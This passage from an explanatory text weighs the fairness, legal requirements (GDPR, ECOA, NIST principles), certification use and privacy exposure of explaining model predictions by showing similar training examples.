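People seem to accept past examples more readily for a house or a blood alcohol level than for a loan or a defendant's future conduct. Binns and colleagues found that people's comments raised generalisation and the loss of dignity, among other concerns. One participant in the study by Dodge and colleagues thought it unfair that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. Another doubted that anyone would still be identical if the software considered more information. But some participants thought it fair to compare people with similar histories.

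Part of this objection is statistical. Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the model had only a few facts about each of them. More people and better features would help.

Another part of the objection would remain even with perfect data, because a defendant did not choose what a similar person did after leaving prison and is not responsible for it. The objection does not arise when houses are compared, and it seldom arises with patients, because doctors compare them to find out what is wrong with their bodies, and a correct diagnosis usually helps the patient. A refused loan, however, harms one person because other people did not repay theirs.

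Any statistical prediction about a person depends on what other people did. A list of feature weights summarises the same records without showing any of those people. Case-based explanations may therefore seem less fair partly because they make the basis of the prediction obvious. If that is right, switching to a more popular style of explanation would make the decision seem fairer without changing it. Binns and colleagues raise a similar worry about explanations that exploit cognitive biases to make a decision seem more just than it is. An institution that gets complaints about its examples should first ask whether it ought to make this kind of prediction at all.

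### Laws, standards and certification

Laws on automated decisions tend to require reasons or information without specifying the form of the explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Binns and colleagues included case-based explanations among the styles that could plausibly satisfy the European rule, but that was the researchers' judgment, not a regulator's. The American rule looks harder to satisfy with an example alone, because a lender who describes a similar customer who defaulted has not said which similarities mattered.

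The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues proposes four principles for systems meant to be explainable. It does not assess witnesses against these principles, but they suggest what a designer would have to provide.

| Principle | What it asks of the system | What this would mean for a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give evidence or reasons for outputs or processes | Almost any witness would do, because this principle sets no standard of quality |
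| Meaningful | Make the explanation understandable to its audience | Test the display on that audience, since a pair that is clear to a developer may puzzle a patient |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process | Show that the witness affected the output, or use a model that predicts from its witnesses |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only under the intended conditions and with enough confidence | Measure the distance to the nearest witness, and withhold the output if it is too large |

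Accuracy is the hardest of these for a witness chosen by similarity. The report gives the example of explaining that a bird is a cardinal because it resembles cardinals in the training set, and includes this among explanations that can be useful without showing precisely how the model works.

In their overview of existing methods, Phillips and colleagues also mention prototypes, which are representative examples of a class, and Koh and Liang's influence functions, but they do not recommend either for any particular use. Dodge notes that a Royal Society policy briefing lists case-based explanation among possible strategies, and he worries that policymakers will take this to mean it is satisfactory. Inclusion in such a list does not show that a bank or hospital can rely on the method.

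In safety certification, an authority has to approve the system before anyone uses it. An explanation can help the authority understand the design only if there is separate evidence that the explanation is correct. After an accident, investigators need to know what caused the failure and in which other situations it could happen. A witness might lead them to a group of mislabelled training images, but they would still have to test the system on many other inputs to find out how far the fault extends.

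The time available also matters. A driver who must take control of a car within seconds needs to know what the system has detected and what to do next, and stopping to study a training image would be dangerous. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis usually has time to compare two images, and an engineer repairing the system can compare hundreds.

### Private and proprietary training data

People who would accept a witness as an explanation may still have no right to see it. Dodge notes that a system can explain by training examples only if the data are accessible and it has permission to show them. He argues that a combination of details such as gender, race, birth date and location can identify someone even in records without names, but he does not test how often people could identify a record.

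The method itself causes some of the exposure, because anyone who sees a real training record learns what it contains and that it was in the training set. If the set contains only patients with a particular disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

Repeated questions make this worse, because a system that displays three records per answer could reveal up to 3,000 records in 1,000 answers. The recidivism model that Dodge and colleagues built had 4,222 training records, so a persistent user could in principle collect a large part of them. The real number would be lower because some records would repeat, but the user could vary the questions to reach new ones.

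Showing a count instead of a record reduces the risk. Dodge and colleagues did this for people with identical features, giving only the number of matches and a percentage. This reveals little about any one person when there are 22 matches, but if there is only one, the percentage is either 0 or 100 and reveals that person's outcome. A designer could set a minimum group size, but then there would often be no count to show for unusual inputs, which are often the ones that need explaining.

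The dermatology trial in Zurich avoided the problem by using a public collection of images. A hospital that wanted to retrieve its own earlier patients' records would have to make sure it had the right to show them. Altering a record could disguise the person, but the altered record would no longer be a real training example and might lose the detail that affected the model.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations can expose proprietary details, and that several explanations together may reveal details that no single explanation does. Counterfactual explanations are less risky because they do not have to reveal how the system works. However, they also do not show the training data, so they are less useful for finding a wrong label.

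For language models, the secrecy of the training data is often a bigger obstacle than its size. Anyone can use OLMoTrace because Ai2 publishes its training data, but users of a model with secret training data cannot make the same search, however fast the method is.

Designers inside the company face fewer of these restrictions. Phillips and colleagues note that how to manage the risk depends on whether the users are internal developers or outside customers. A company can let a small team inspect the records behind an error, log what they look at, and give customers a different kind of explanation. The person affected by the error could not then check the pair. An independent reviewer could examine it in confidence, but the person would still have to take the reviewer's word.
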